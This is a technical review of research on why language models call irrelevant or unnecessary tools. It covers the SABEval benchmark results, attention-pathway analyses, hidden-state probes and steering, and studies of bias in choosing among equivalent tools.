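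For comparison, they also gave each request a randomly chosen tool, which they describe as the usual method in earlier tests. The cricket request might come with a tool for comparing loans. That tool is irrelevant and its parameters don't fit the request, so a model can decline it for either reason. The intended rule and the parameter rule give the same answer on nearly all such cases, as the location and shape rules did on the i.i.d. images of stars and moons.

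Random pairing rarely tests for this error. If each of the 101 templates has the same number of sibling tools, a random draw picks a tool from the request's own template about once in 101 cases. A model that wrongly called 40% of sibling tools would then make this error in only about 0.4% of test cases.

### Error rates on sibling tools

Liu and colleagues tested five open models. Three are general-purpose models from the Qwen3 family. The other two, ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B, are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with further training in tool use. To measure the tool invocation rate without generating whole replies, the researchers checked whether the model's most likely first token, or unit of text, was the one that opens a tool call. They also read the full replies on the base dataset and found that no call named a nonexistent tool.

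| Model | Random tools | Sibling tools | Sibling tools with four added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

For the last column, GPT-4o proposed additional parameters for every template, people checked them, and GPT-4o then wrote new requests that supplied values for them. The error rate rose with each added parameter. On the templates set aside for testing, Qwen3-14B's error rate was 41.4% with no added parameters, and 59.5%, 74.7%, 83.9% and 91.0% with one, two, three and four.

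Each added parameter also adds a matching detail to the request, which makes the word that rules the tool out a smaller part of it. The increase therefore doesn't show whether models respond to the number of parameters they can fill or to the amount of matching text.

A low rate such as Watt-Tool's could reflect a reluctance to call tools. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), which tested tool use in very small models, describes a model that passed about 56% of the prompts where no call was needed, but only because it made one call across all 238 prompts in the test. Watt-Tool does not show this reluctance, since it handled 84% of single-call tasks correctly on ACEBench, a general test of tool use, compared with 71% for Qwen3-8B.

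ToolACE and Watt-Tool started from the same Llama model and received the same default instructions, which told them to point out when they could not use any of the functions. ToolACE's error rate was still almost four times as high as Watt-Tool's. Differences in their further training probably explain most of this gap.

### What random pairing implies for existing tests

Liu and colleagues conclude that random pairing makes models look much better at rejecting irrelevant tools than they are. Their comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that every earlier test gives error rates near zero. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, which supplied some of their tools, includes cases where the model should not call any tool. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say they combined functions and prompts from experts with others from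 users.

According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models correctly declined to call a tool in only 80.2% of BFCL's irrelevance cases on average, and error rates among open models reached 37.5%. Some of BFCL's irrelevant tools must therefore be much more likely to be called than a random one. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang et al., 2026) describes a case in which the user wants the area of a triangle and the only available tool calculates body mass index. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, called the tool and entered the triangle's height as a person's height.

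Researchers already knew that models call irrelevant tools. SABEval adds control over what makes such a tool tempting. BFCL's irrelevance score combines cases where the tool's parameters fit the request with cases where they do not, so it does not show how many of a model's errors come from the fit.

### Changing one parameter

To test whether parameter fit causes the calls, Liu and colleagues kept each request and changed one parameter of the tool. They started from the version of SABEval with one added parameter. The Switch tool illustrates the three changes:

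- addition: the tool gains a parameter for whether to include downloadable extras, which the request does not mention;
- removal: the tool loses its region parameter, which leaves "Canadian" without a place;
- substitution: the parameter for extras replaces the region parameter, so both problems occur together.

The model should decline in every version. The table shows the tool invocation rates for Qwen3, including those of a larger model the researchers added for this test.

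| Change to the tool | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Addition | 52.9% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| Removal | 33.8% | 26.1% | 35.3% | 41.5% |
| Substitution | 32.1% | 23.2% | 29.9% | 34.5% |

Substitution cut the rate by 45% to 57% in these four models and by 83% in Watt-Tool. Since the request stayed the same, the change to the tool's parameters must have caused the drop.

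All three changes break the bijection, but their effects differ greatly. Addition lowered the Qwen3 rates by 7 to 10 points, and removal lowered them by 21 to 27. These models seem to respond mainly to whether the tool has a parameter for every value the user mentioned, and much less to whether the user supplied every value the tool needs. Even with a value missing, Qwen3-32B began a call in more than half of the cases. Some of the added parameters, such as yes-or-no settings, may be easy to guess.

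The two Llama-based models were more sensitive to a missing value. Addition lowered the probability of a call by more than 5% of its original value in 82% of cases for ToolACE and 87% for Watt-Tool, compared with 39% to 43% for the three smaller Qwen3 models. This is likely because ToolACE and Watt-Tool are instructed by default to point out missing parameters, while the Qwen3 models are not.

Removing a parameter also changes what the tool can do, which weakens the evidence from the counterfactuals. A Switch tool without a region parameter can't check a Canadian shop, so it is a slightly worse match for the user's goal. A model that judged relevance by degrees would call it less often, even if it did not use parameter fit as a shortcut. Adding a parameter hardly reduces what the tool can do, and for Qwen3 it had the smallest effect, as this explanation would predict. The experiment therefore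 shows that parameters influence the decision, but doesn't establish that models fail to consider relevance.

### How much closeness of topic contributes

After substitution, Qwen3-8B still called the irrelevant tool in 23.2% of cases, hundreds of times its rate of 0.04% for random tools. So a complete fit between attributes and parameters can't explain all the errors. Sibling tools also share a topic with the request. For instance, the Switch tool does what the user wants, but for another platform.

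Part of the 23.2% may still come from parameter fit. The tools in this version of SABEval have two to five parameters, and substitution replaces only one of them. Separating the two influences would take four kinds of cases, of which the published results for Qwen3-8B cover three:

| | Parameters fit | Parameters do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Close topic | 53.4% | 23.2% (one parameter replaced) |
| Distant topic | not tested | 0.04% (random tools, no added parameters) |

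An example of the missing kind is a request for a cricketer's profile, paired with a tool that takes a person's full name and looks up library fines. If models declined nearly all such tools, parameter fit would matter only when the topic was already close. The triangle example suggests that a partial fit can lead to a call even when the topics are far apart, but it is a single case from a small model.

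*When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about the effect of topic. The study asked six models 500 questions that they could nearly always answer from their own knowledge. Each question came with a tool that covered the same subject but could not supply the answer. For example, one question asks which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, and its tool looks up current weather. The question names no city to look up, so a model that calls the tool is responding to the topic rather than to a matching parameter.

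The tool invocation rate ranged from 2.4% for GPT-OSS 20B to 76.0% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 26.0%. The questions do not completely isolate the effect of topic, because some contain a detail that could fill a parameter. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" names a place, and the tool offered with it looks up data about places. These questions also needed no tool, whereas a SABEval request needs one that is missing.

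In the same experiment, a low tool invocation rate did not guarantee a good reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the unnecessary tool in only 7.8% of cases, but its share of correct answers fell from 99.4% without the tool to 23.4% with it. In one case, it could name the instrument that measures wind speed when it had no tool, but when it had the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. SABEval counts a reply as a success whenever it does not begin a tool call, even if the reply is unhelpful.

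In very small models, a value in the prompt that fits a tool can be almost enough to trigger a call. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* used prompts that mention a software vulnerability, a network address or a shell command but ask only a conceptual question about it. A model with 600 million parameters made a call on 21 of 23 prompts (91.3%) and one with 1 billion parameters on 18 (78.3%), though 23 prompts are too few to compare the two models. Topic and fit also occur together in these prompts, since a vulnerability's identifier is both the subject of the question and the value that a lookup tool would take.

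An experiment by Malagnino and colleagues suggests that models can detect that a tool is irrelevant even when every parameter fits. They took 192 BFCL requests and replaced the correct tool's name and description with those of an unsuitable function from the same field, but kept the parameters. A hotel booking request, for example, came with a tool that only checks availability. In all four open models they examined, this strengthened an internal signal that the tool does not apply. Rewording the correct tool without changing its meaning had little effect on the signal. They did not report how often the models called the altered tools, so the result does not replicate SABEval's error rates. The next section examines how a model's detection of irrelevance competes internally with the parameter fit.

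### Text similarity and the flattening test

A tool whose parameters fit a request also tends to resemble the request in wording, and models might respond to the wording instead of the parameters. Liu and colleagues tested this by "flattening" tools, or moving parameters into their descriptions. In their example, a man with overpronation, a foot condition, wants advice on hiking shoes, and the tool recommends sandals based on foot condition and gender. The flattened tool recommends "male sandals" and takes only the foot condition. Its description now contains a detail from the request, but the model has one fewer parameter to fill.

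They applied this to the cases with four added parameters and measured text similarity with a separate model that converts texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The other rows give tool invocation rates.

| Parameters moved into the description | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (out of 100) | 52.3 | 54.7 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.1% | 77.6% | 71.6% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
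| Qwen3-14B | 90.4% | 88.1% | 82.1% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 71.5% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 63.1% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 40.0% | 38.9% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 24.9% |

Similarity rose while wrong calls fell, so models do not simply call whichever tool's text is most similar to the request. Matching text may still have an effect, because flattening also removes parameters. If matching text and fillable parameters both encourage calls, but parameters have the stronger effect, wrong calls would still fall.

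A comparison with the base dataset suggests that both the parameters and the description matter. A flattened tool, with four parameters moved into its description, has as many parameters left as a tool in the base dataset. If only the parameters mattered, the error rates should be about the same. But Qwen3-8B called 57.1% of the flattened tools and 34.3% of the tools in the base dataset, and the other four models showed gaps of 14 to 29 points.

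Four extra parameters raised Qwen3-8B's rate by 49 points, and moving four into the description lowered it by only 26. For ToolACE, the increase was 31 points, and flattening lowered the rate by 8. Details that match the description seem to encourage a call even when they fill no parameter. The comparison is rough because the requests in the two datasets differ, and the longer ones may lead to more calls for other reasons. A cleaner control would keep the number of parameters constant and add matching details only to the description.

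### Reasoning and model size

Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they reply. Liu and colleagues switched it off for the main experiments, then compared the models with and without it on 250 cases from ten templates.

| | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-14B, thinking off | Qwen3-14B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
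| Original sibling tool | 47.2% | 30.8% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| One parameter replaced | 21.6% | 15.6% | 26.8% | 14.0% |

Thinking reduced wrong calls by about a third in the smaller model and by more than 40% in the larger one. Replacing a parameter roughly halved the rate of wrong calls with or without thinking, so parameter fit had about the same proportional influence in both modes. These figures come from only ten templates and could change considerably in a larger sample.

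*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reaches a different conclusion, that strengthening a model's reasoning increases tool hallucination. In one of its tasks, the user explicitly asks for a certain tool, but only an unsuitable one is available. The model is scored as wrong if it calls the unsuitable tool, claims that the missing tool exists, or tries to create the missing tool. SABEval would not count the last two as errors. Improving a model's reasoning in general also differs from letting the same model think before it replies, so both results can be right.

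Larger models did not do steadily better. With one added parameter, Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, at 53.4%, and Qwen3-32B the highest, at 62.2%. The 4B and 14B models were both at 60.4%. All four belong to one family and are small by the standards of 2026, so the comparison can't be extended to the largest systems.

### Narrow test conditions and newer models

Each SABEval case has one tool, one request and no further conversation. Agents often have many tools, and a model may be less likely to call an irrelevant tool whose parameters fit when the right one is also available. (A later section covers choosing among several usable tools.) In the tools taken from existing tests, every parameter is required, and every request supplies all the values. Real tools often have optional parameters and real users leave things out, so an exact one-to-one match between values and parameters is probably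 less common than a partial fit.

The error rates also do not estimate how often deployed systems make this mistake, because SABEval includes only cases where the mistake is possible. The frequency in practice depends on how often a system lacks the right tool but has a similar one. A shop assistant program that covers only one platform might get such requests every day, while one with tools for all the major platforms rarely would.

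As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run SABEval, or another test that separates parameter fit from relevance, on the leading commercial models. The nearest evidence is from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models as agents in simulated software environments. Each task has a version that the agent can complete and another with a single change that means the agent should decline or ask about it. In one of eight categories, the agent should decline because its tools are insufficient.

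The benchmark measures how often a model correctly declines the altered version, counting only pairs whose original version it handled correctly. In the insufficient-tools category, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 77.8%, GPT-5.1 46.4% and the older GPT-4o 47.5%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a few cases can change a score noticeably.

These results suggest that some models from 2026 can reliably recognise when they lack a necessary tool. But the tasks do not control whether the remaining tools have parameters that fit the request. If nothing similar to the missing tool is left, the task does not test for the error that SABEval measures. A model with a perfect score could therefore still often make attribute-matching errors on sibling tools. SABEval's data are public, and each case needs only one reply. Researchers could run it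 on a commercial model without access to first-token probabilities by counting the calls in the model's replies.

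## How relevance and parameter fit compete inside the model

A model that calls the Nintendo Switch tool for a PlayStation question may have missed the mismatch, or it may have detected the mismatch and called the tool anyway because it gave more weight to the fitting parameters. The error rates on SABEval are compatible with both explanations, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the model.

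At each layer, a language model has a hidden state for every token, a list of thousands of numbers that stores what the model has computed at that position. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to that token and every earlier one, then adds information from them to the token's hidden state in proportion to the weights. If a head at "PlayStation" in the request gives a large weight to "Nintendo" in the tool definition, later layers can compare the two. The hidden state at the prompt's last token determines the first token of the reply, and therefore whether the reply begins with a tool call.

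### Contrastive Attention Attribution

Liu and colleagues developed Contrastive Attention Attribution to find the attention weights behind this decision. Many earlier methods depend on comparing two prompts token by token, so the prompts have to line up exactly. Replacing a Switch tool with a PlayStation tool can change the number of tokens. The new method compares totals over longer stretches of text instead, in five steps:

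1. Measure how strongly the model favours a call. The score is m = log P(call) − log P(decline), where P(call) is the probability of the token that opens a tool call and P(decline) is the probability of the likeliest token that opens a refusal. For Qwen3, the refusal tokens are "The", "I", "None" and "It". To study what suppresses calls, the researchers use the same score with its sign reversed.
2. Measure the effect of one attention weight by setting it to zero. Its importance is m(x) − m(x with α = 0). Suppose P(call) is 0.6 and P(decline) is 0.3, so that m is log 2, or 0.69. If removing the weight swaps the two probabilities, m becomes −0.69 and the importance is 1.39.
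3. Approximate that effect for all weights at once. A prompt of 300 tokens gives each head about 45,000 weights, and Qwen3-8B has about 1,150 heads, so testing every weight separately would take some 52 million runs. The slope of m with respect to α gives the estimate α × ∂m/∂α, and one forward and one backward pass through the network yield it for every weight.
4. Pool the estimates. The researchers divide each prompt into spans, such as the tool definition, the request and the instruction on output format. For each head and each pair of spans, they add up the importance of all the weights that connect the two spans, then average the totals over many cases.
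5. Subtract the score on counterfactual cases. The researchers first set negative totals to zero and rescale the others so that the largest is 1. If a head scores 0.8 when a PlayStation request comes with a Switch tool and 0.7 when it comes with a PlayStation tool, the difference of 0.1 suggests that the head mostly responds to something the two cases share. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 would tie its effect to the mismatch.

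The score in the first step compares two probabilities because a single probability hardly changes when it is close to 0 or 1, which would hide the effect of a weight. The slope in the third step gives only a rough estimate when the effect does not shrink linearly as α goes to zero.

The choice of counterfactual determines which factor the subtraction isolates. For relevance, Liu and colleagues used cases where the model declined to call the irrelevant tool but called the right tool when given it. For parameter fit, they used cases where the model called the irrelevant tool but declined after they replaced one of its parameters. They sampled 500 cases of each kind from the version of SABEval with one added parameter. In Qwen3-8B, they kept the 23 highest-scoring connections for each factor.

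Both comparisons use only pairs in which the model's decision changed. A weight that only carries out a decision made elsewhere in the network could therefore score as high as one that compares the tool with the request. The method is better at showing when a weight matters than at showing what it computes.

### The semantic and structural pathways

Liu and colleagues call the first set of weights the semantic pathway, which checks relevance and suppresses the call. The second, the structural pathway, matches the request's details to the tool's parameters and promotes the call. In Qwen3-8B the two pathways lie in similar layers but connect different parts of the prompt. Much of the semantic pathway runs through the request. In the structural pathway, the end of the prompt attends strongly to the instruction that specifies the tool-call format.

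The pathways draw on different parts of the prompt in different models. In ToolACE and Watt-Tool, the structural pathway is not concentrated on the format instruction. ToolACE's semantic pathway draws heavily on the default instruction to reject unsuitable tools, so its relevance check seems to depend on that text.

The researchers compared the strengths of the pathways by removing groups of weights and measuring how far the score m moved. In wrong calls, the semantic pathway was weaker and the structural pathway stronger than in correct refusals. Each parameter added to the tools shifted the balance further towards the structural pathway, consistent with the rise in error rates.

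That comparison only shows a correlation, so Liu and colleagues also changed the pathways by multiplying their attention weights by a factor ρ. Scaling up the semantic pathway reduced wrong calls, and scaling up the structural pathway increased them. For at least some errors, this supports the second explanation, that the model computes evidence against the call but other evidence outweighs it.

### Attention scaling and other remedies

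As a remedy, Liu and colleagues multiply the semantic pathway by 1.1 to 1.5 and the structural pathway by 0.5 to 0.9. They chose the factors on validation data by counting both calls to irrelevant tools and missed calls to the right ones. Like last-layer retraining, the method reweights existing evidence, but it needs no further training.

The table compares remedies for Qwen3-8B on tools with one added parameter. The starting rate is slightly lower than the 53.4% in the full dataset because these cases come only from templates set aside for testing. ACEBench measures whether the model still makes correct calls when suitable tools are available.

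| Remedy | Wrong calls on SABEval | ACEBench, single call | ACEBench, parallel calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 71% | 62% |
| Instruction to point out when no tool can be used | 34.3% | 72% | 66% |
| Attention scaling | 6.5% | 67% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.5% | not reported | not reported |
| One full worked example in the prompt | 84.1% | not reported | not reported |
| The logic of a refusal described in a sentence | 49.4% | not reported | not reported |

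Attention scaling lowered Qwen3-8B's score by four points on single calls and raised it by four on parallel calls. In the other four models, ACEBench scores changed by between −2 and +1 points, while wrong calls fell to between 3.0% and 14.3%. The remedy was least effective for Qwen3-4B, which still called 36.0% of irrelevant tools with four added parameters.

The instruction did not help ToolACE or Watt-Tool, probably because their default instructions already contain a similar sentence. Giving Qwen3-8B a full worked example, with a tool, a request and a correct refusal, raised the error rate by more than 30 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that another complete tool definition strengthens the structural bias. They used one randomly chosen example, so a different one might do less harm.

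Fine-tuning produced the lowest error rate, but that does not show that the model learned to judge relevance in general. A model that never called a tool would have a 0% error rate on SABEval. The test templates were new to the fine-tuned model, but they came from the same procedure as its training data. A rule such as "decline when the category in the request differs from the one in the tool's name" would do well on all of them. That rule would wrongly decline a general athlete tool for a question about a cricketer and wrongly accept a tool that only checks hotel availability when the user wants to book a room. Liu and colleagues describe the result as strong in-distribution performance. Attention scaling was also tuned on SABEval, but its ACEBench scores at least rule out that it simply stops the model from calling tools.

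### T-Lens: reading a signal that the tool does not fit

T-Lens, which Malagnino and colleagues published in November 2026, reads the model's hidden state after the model has proposed a call and withholds the call if the tool does not seem to fit. It does not change the model's calculations.

The method uses the Jacobian lens, which links words in the model's vocabulary to directions in the hidden state. Malagnino and colleagues averaged the directions for six words that describe a mismatch, such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable", and subtracted the average for their opposites. The resulting direction mixed poor fit with general uncertainty, so they split it. One part lies along four known directions for kinds of uncertainty. A second part, which they call applicability, lies along directions for pairs such as "necessary" and "unnecessary" or "compatible" and "incompatible". They discarded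 the rest, which mostly reflected the words they had started from.

Each proposed call receives the score

s = z(u) + z(a) + z(e),

where u and a measure how far the hidden state points in the uncertainty and applicability directions, and e is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure what to write. The function z puts the three numbers on a common scale. To set the threshold, the researchers used only calls on requests that need a tool and aimed to block 5% of them. The method needs no examples of wrong calls.

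In the triangle example, where Gemma-3-4B used a body-mass-index tool to find an area, the entropy was higher than for 89% of the necessary calls and the uncertainty component was higher than for 69%. Neither alone would have stopped the call, but applicability was at the 95th percentile and brought the total just over the threshold. The model's hidden state contained a sign that the tool did not fit, even though the model was not unusually unsure of the call.

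Malagnino and colleagues tested nine models on BFCL. For some models, they tested both describing the tools in an ordinary prompt and using the model's built-in function-calling format. The table shows the share of wrong calls that T-Lens prevented, then the share of necessary calls it blocked.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Function-calling format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.5% / 6.5% | 54.0% / 7.6% |
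| Qwen3-8B | 74.5% / 7.0% | 66.4% / 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.0% / 4.5% | 64.0% / 7.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.7% / 5.7% | 31.3% / 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% / 4.2% | 76.3% / 5.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 33.8% / 5.8% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.2% / 10.9% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.9% / 4.6% | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.5% / 8.4% | not tested |

On average, T-Lens prevented 56.4% of wrong calls and blocked 6.3% of necessary ones. Entropy alone prevented 41.4%, but it did better than T-Lens for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B in the function-calling format. In Qwen3-32B, the two components corresponded to unrelated words such as "semicolon", so the method may not have found a meaningful direction there.

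With thresholds set to block exactly 5% of necessary calls, T-Lens prevented 55.2% of wrong calls on a second benchmark, RelyToolBench, and 16.5% on a third, MetaTool. Asking the model whether its proposed call was right prevented 34.7% of wrong calls on MetaTool, but required an extra model call each time. Thresholds set on BFCL's expert-written requests blocked 18.8% of necessary calls when the researchers applied them to requests from real users.

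A control experiment casts some doubt on what the applicability direction represents. When Malagnino and colleagues started from pairs of opposites unrelated to tools, such as "happy" and "unhappy", the resulting scores still prevented 53.8% of wrong calls on average. Much of the signal may therefore be a general negative evaluation rather than a judgement about the tool.

### Signals that a tool is unnecessary

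Several other studies from 2026 look for a related signal of whether the model needs a tool at all. Most use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the model's hidden state.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six models tasks that ranged from naming the capital of France to arithmetic with trillions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model failed the task without one. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Yet a probe that read each model's hidden state before the reply began separated tasks that needed a tool from those that did not, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.96 across models.

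Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the model's opening words, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a sentence saying that it needs one. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The probe carries useful information, but they acknowledge that it may partly pick up surface signs of difficulty, such as long numbers. Its AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80 when they applied it to six outside question sets without retraining.

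*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan et al., 2026) used a stricter test of necessity, counting a tool as unnecessary only if the model answered correctly without it in all ten attempts. By this measure, Qwen3-8B called a calculator needlessly on 38.2% of 4,000 arithmetic problems. The researchers trained one probe to predict whether the tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. In most of the mismatches they traced, the necessity probe was right but the model did not act accordingly, often even when the probe was confident.

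The two probes were almost perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, just before the model chooses its first word. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so this suggests that necessity and action are not linked, rather than that they actively conflict.

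Cheng and colleagues describe the pattern as a gap between knowing and doing, but their evidence of "knowing" comes from a probe they trained on the correct labels. When they asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers correlated only weakly with actual need, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.23 on arithmetic. The hidden state contains the information, but the model may never form anything like a judgement from it.

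In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search source that kept returning nothing useful. The agents called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped searching because of it. They stopped reliably only when the surrounding program made them answer after five consecutive useless results.

These studies make it more plausible that a model could detect that a tool is irrelevant and call it anyway. They don't test attribute-matching errors directly, since a calculator can solve an easy sum even if the model does not need it.

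### What probes and interventions can establish

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains enough information to predict something, but not that the model uses that information, or even that it computed it for that purpose. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict which tool a request needed from the hidden state, but a separate text model that had read only the request predicted it about as well. The hidden state may therefore reflect what the request is about rather than which tool the model is preparing to call.

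Researchers can test whether an internal signal drives behaviour by changing the signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. Cheng and colleagues reversed 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic by pushing the hidden state along the action direction. They could not test necessity this way, because no output directly shows what the model has registered, so they call their necessity result correlational. They also reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic from 41.6% to 9.4% by using the necessity probe to force or forbid calls. This shows that the probe is useful as an outside controller, but not that the model itself relies on the same signal.

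A direction that separates the cases almost perfectly may still be of little practical use. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model that called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages, though most needed none. It even ran a Wikipedia search for "hi". A single direction separated prompts that needed a tool from prompts that did not with an AUC of 0.998. But with the system's existing hand-written rules already in place, steering along that direction raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159.

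*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed intervention on the decision to call a tool. The researchers wrote pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs where Qwen3-8B called a tool only for the first request. They averaged the difference in the hidden state at layer 24 over 300 pairs to get a "tool-call vector". On 200 new pairs, adding the vector made the model call a tool for every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call for a "write" request.

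The same vector worked in much longer conversations with 16 to 43 tools, though less completely. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced calls in 70.0% of turns where the model would otherwise have answered in text. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

Gong and colleagues also found that the prompt itself strongly inclines the model to call a tool. With only the template for formatting a tool call in front of the request, the probability that Qwen3-8B would make a call was nearly 1 for both neutral requests and requests to discuss code. With the role instructions and the tool definition but no template, it was close to zero. Verbs such as "discuss" prevent the call by activating internal features that counteract this tendency, some of which seem to represent that a tool is unnecessary. When the researchers switched off five of the 655,360 features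 they had identified, the model called a tool for 25.5% of the "discuss" requests, up from none.

Like Liu and colleagues, Gong and colleagues found that signals promoting a call compete with signals suppressing it, and that Qwen3-8B draws on the format instruction when it makes a call. But Gong's team changed the verb and did not examine whether the tool suited the request, so the features they switched off may not be the ones that detect an irrelevant tool.

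Scaling the semantic pathway remains the most direct intervention on relevance itself. Malagnino and colleagues have not yet tested whether pushing the hidden state along their applicability direction changes the model's decision. Doing so on SABEval would show whether the signal that T-Lens reads affects that decision. If wrong calls fell while calls to the right sibling tool continued, the direction would be part of the relevance check. If both fell equally, it would only suppress tool calls in general.

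## How wording and position decide between several tools

In SABEval, the model only has to decide whether to call a single tool. When several tools could do the same job, a model also has to choose which one to call, and the wording and order of the tool definitions in the prompt can influence that choice.

### Retrieval, listing and selection

Listing every tool from a large library in the prompt would often be impractical. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) mentions a library with 16,464 functions in 49 categories. Instead, a retriever first selects a short list of tools that match the request. A program then writes their definitions into the prompt in some order, and the language model picks one and fills in its parameters.

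Most retrievers score each tool separately by how similar its description is to the request. Some count shared words. Others, called dense retrievers, compare numerical representations of the two texts, so they can match different words with similar meanings. Both kinds score only the description, so a tool whose description fits the request can score well even if the tool does not work. *GRETEL* (2025) calls this a "semantic-functional gap".

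Dense retrievers still depend heavily on surface features. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested them on text passages rather than tools, using pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, spelled a name exactly as the question did, repeated that name, or put the answer near the beginning.

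Another test combined several of these features in pairs of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. When the question was who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name and mentioned its reviews but not its publisher. The other named the publisher in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Across 250 such pairs, eight retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often ordinary searches fail. Tool descriptions are also shorter than most documents, so position within the text should matter less.

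At least part of the position effect comes from the training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on documents with the relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end. Balancing the three positions reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) found that retrievers also favour passages naming an answer that is likely given what the model has learned, even when the passage states the wrong relation.

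### Ten clusters of equivalent tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied tool selection on its own. They grouped tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, into ten clusters of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language. For each cluster, they prepared 100 requests that all five tools could handle. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool appeared once in each position.

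An unbiased model would call each of the K tools in a cluster equally often. If P_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, the bias is the total variation distance from an even split:

δ = ½ × sum over i of |P_i − 1/K|.

Suppose the five shares are 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0%. They differ from an even 20% by 40, 0, 10, 10 and 20 points, which add up to 80. Half of that total is 40 points, so δ is 0.40. To make the split even, 40% of the calls would have to go to a different tool. The highest possible δ with five tools is 0.80.

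The same formula measures position bias if P_i is the share of calls that go to position i. The table gives both measures, averaged over the clusters, and the mean of the two.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
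| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The mean of tool bias and position bias understates how biased a model is. Because the list rotates, a model that always calls the same tool has a tool bias of 0.80 and a position bias of 0, and a model that always calls the first tool listed has the reverse. Both have a mean of only 0.40, so the values in the last column are high.

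The models tended to rely more on position in clusters where no tool was a clear favourite. Five of the seven models, all except GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA, tended to favour the same tools, which suggests that they respond to similar features of the tools. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2, which makes its output more random, lowered its mean bias only a little, from about 0.350 to 0.285.

### Which features predict the choice

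To find out what makes a tool popular, Blankenstein and colleagues recorded seven features of each of the 50 tools, including the similarity of its descriptions to the requests, its age, its number of parameters, and the length, readability and promotional wording of its text. Similarity was the best predictor. The correlation between a tool's share of calls and the similarity of its function's description to the requests was 0.41 for Qwen3 235B and 0.33 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation between share of calls and number of parameters ranged from −0.19 to 0.04.

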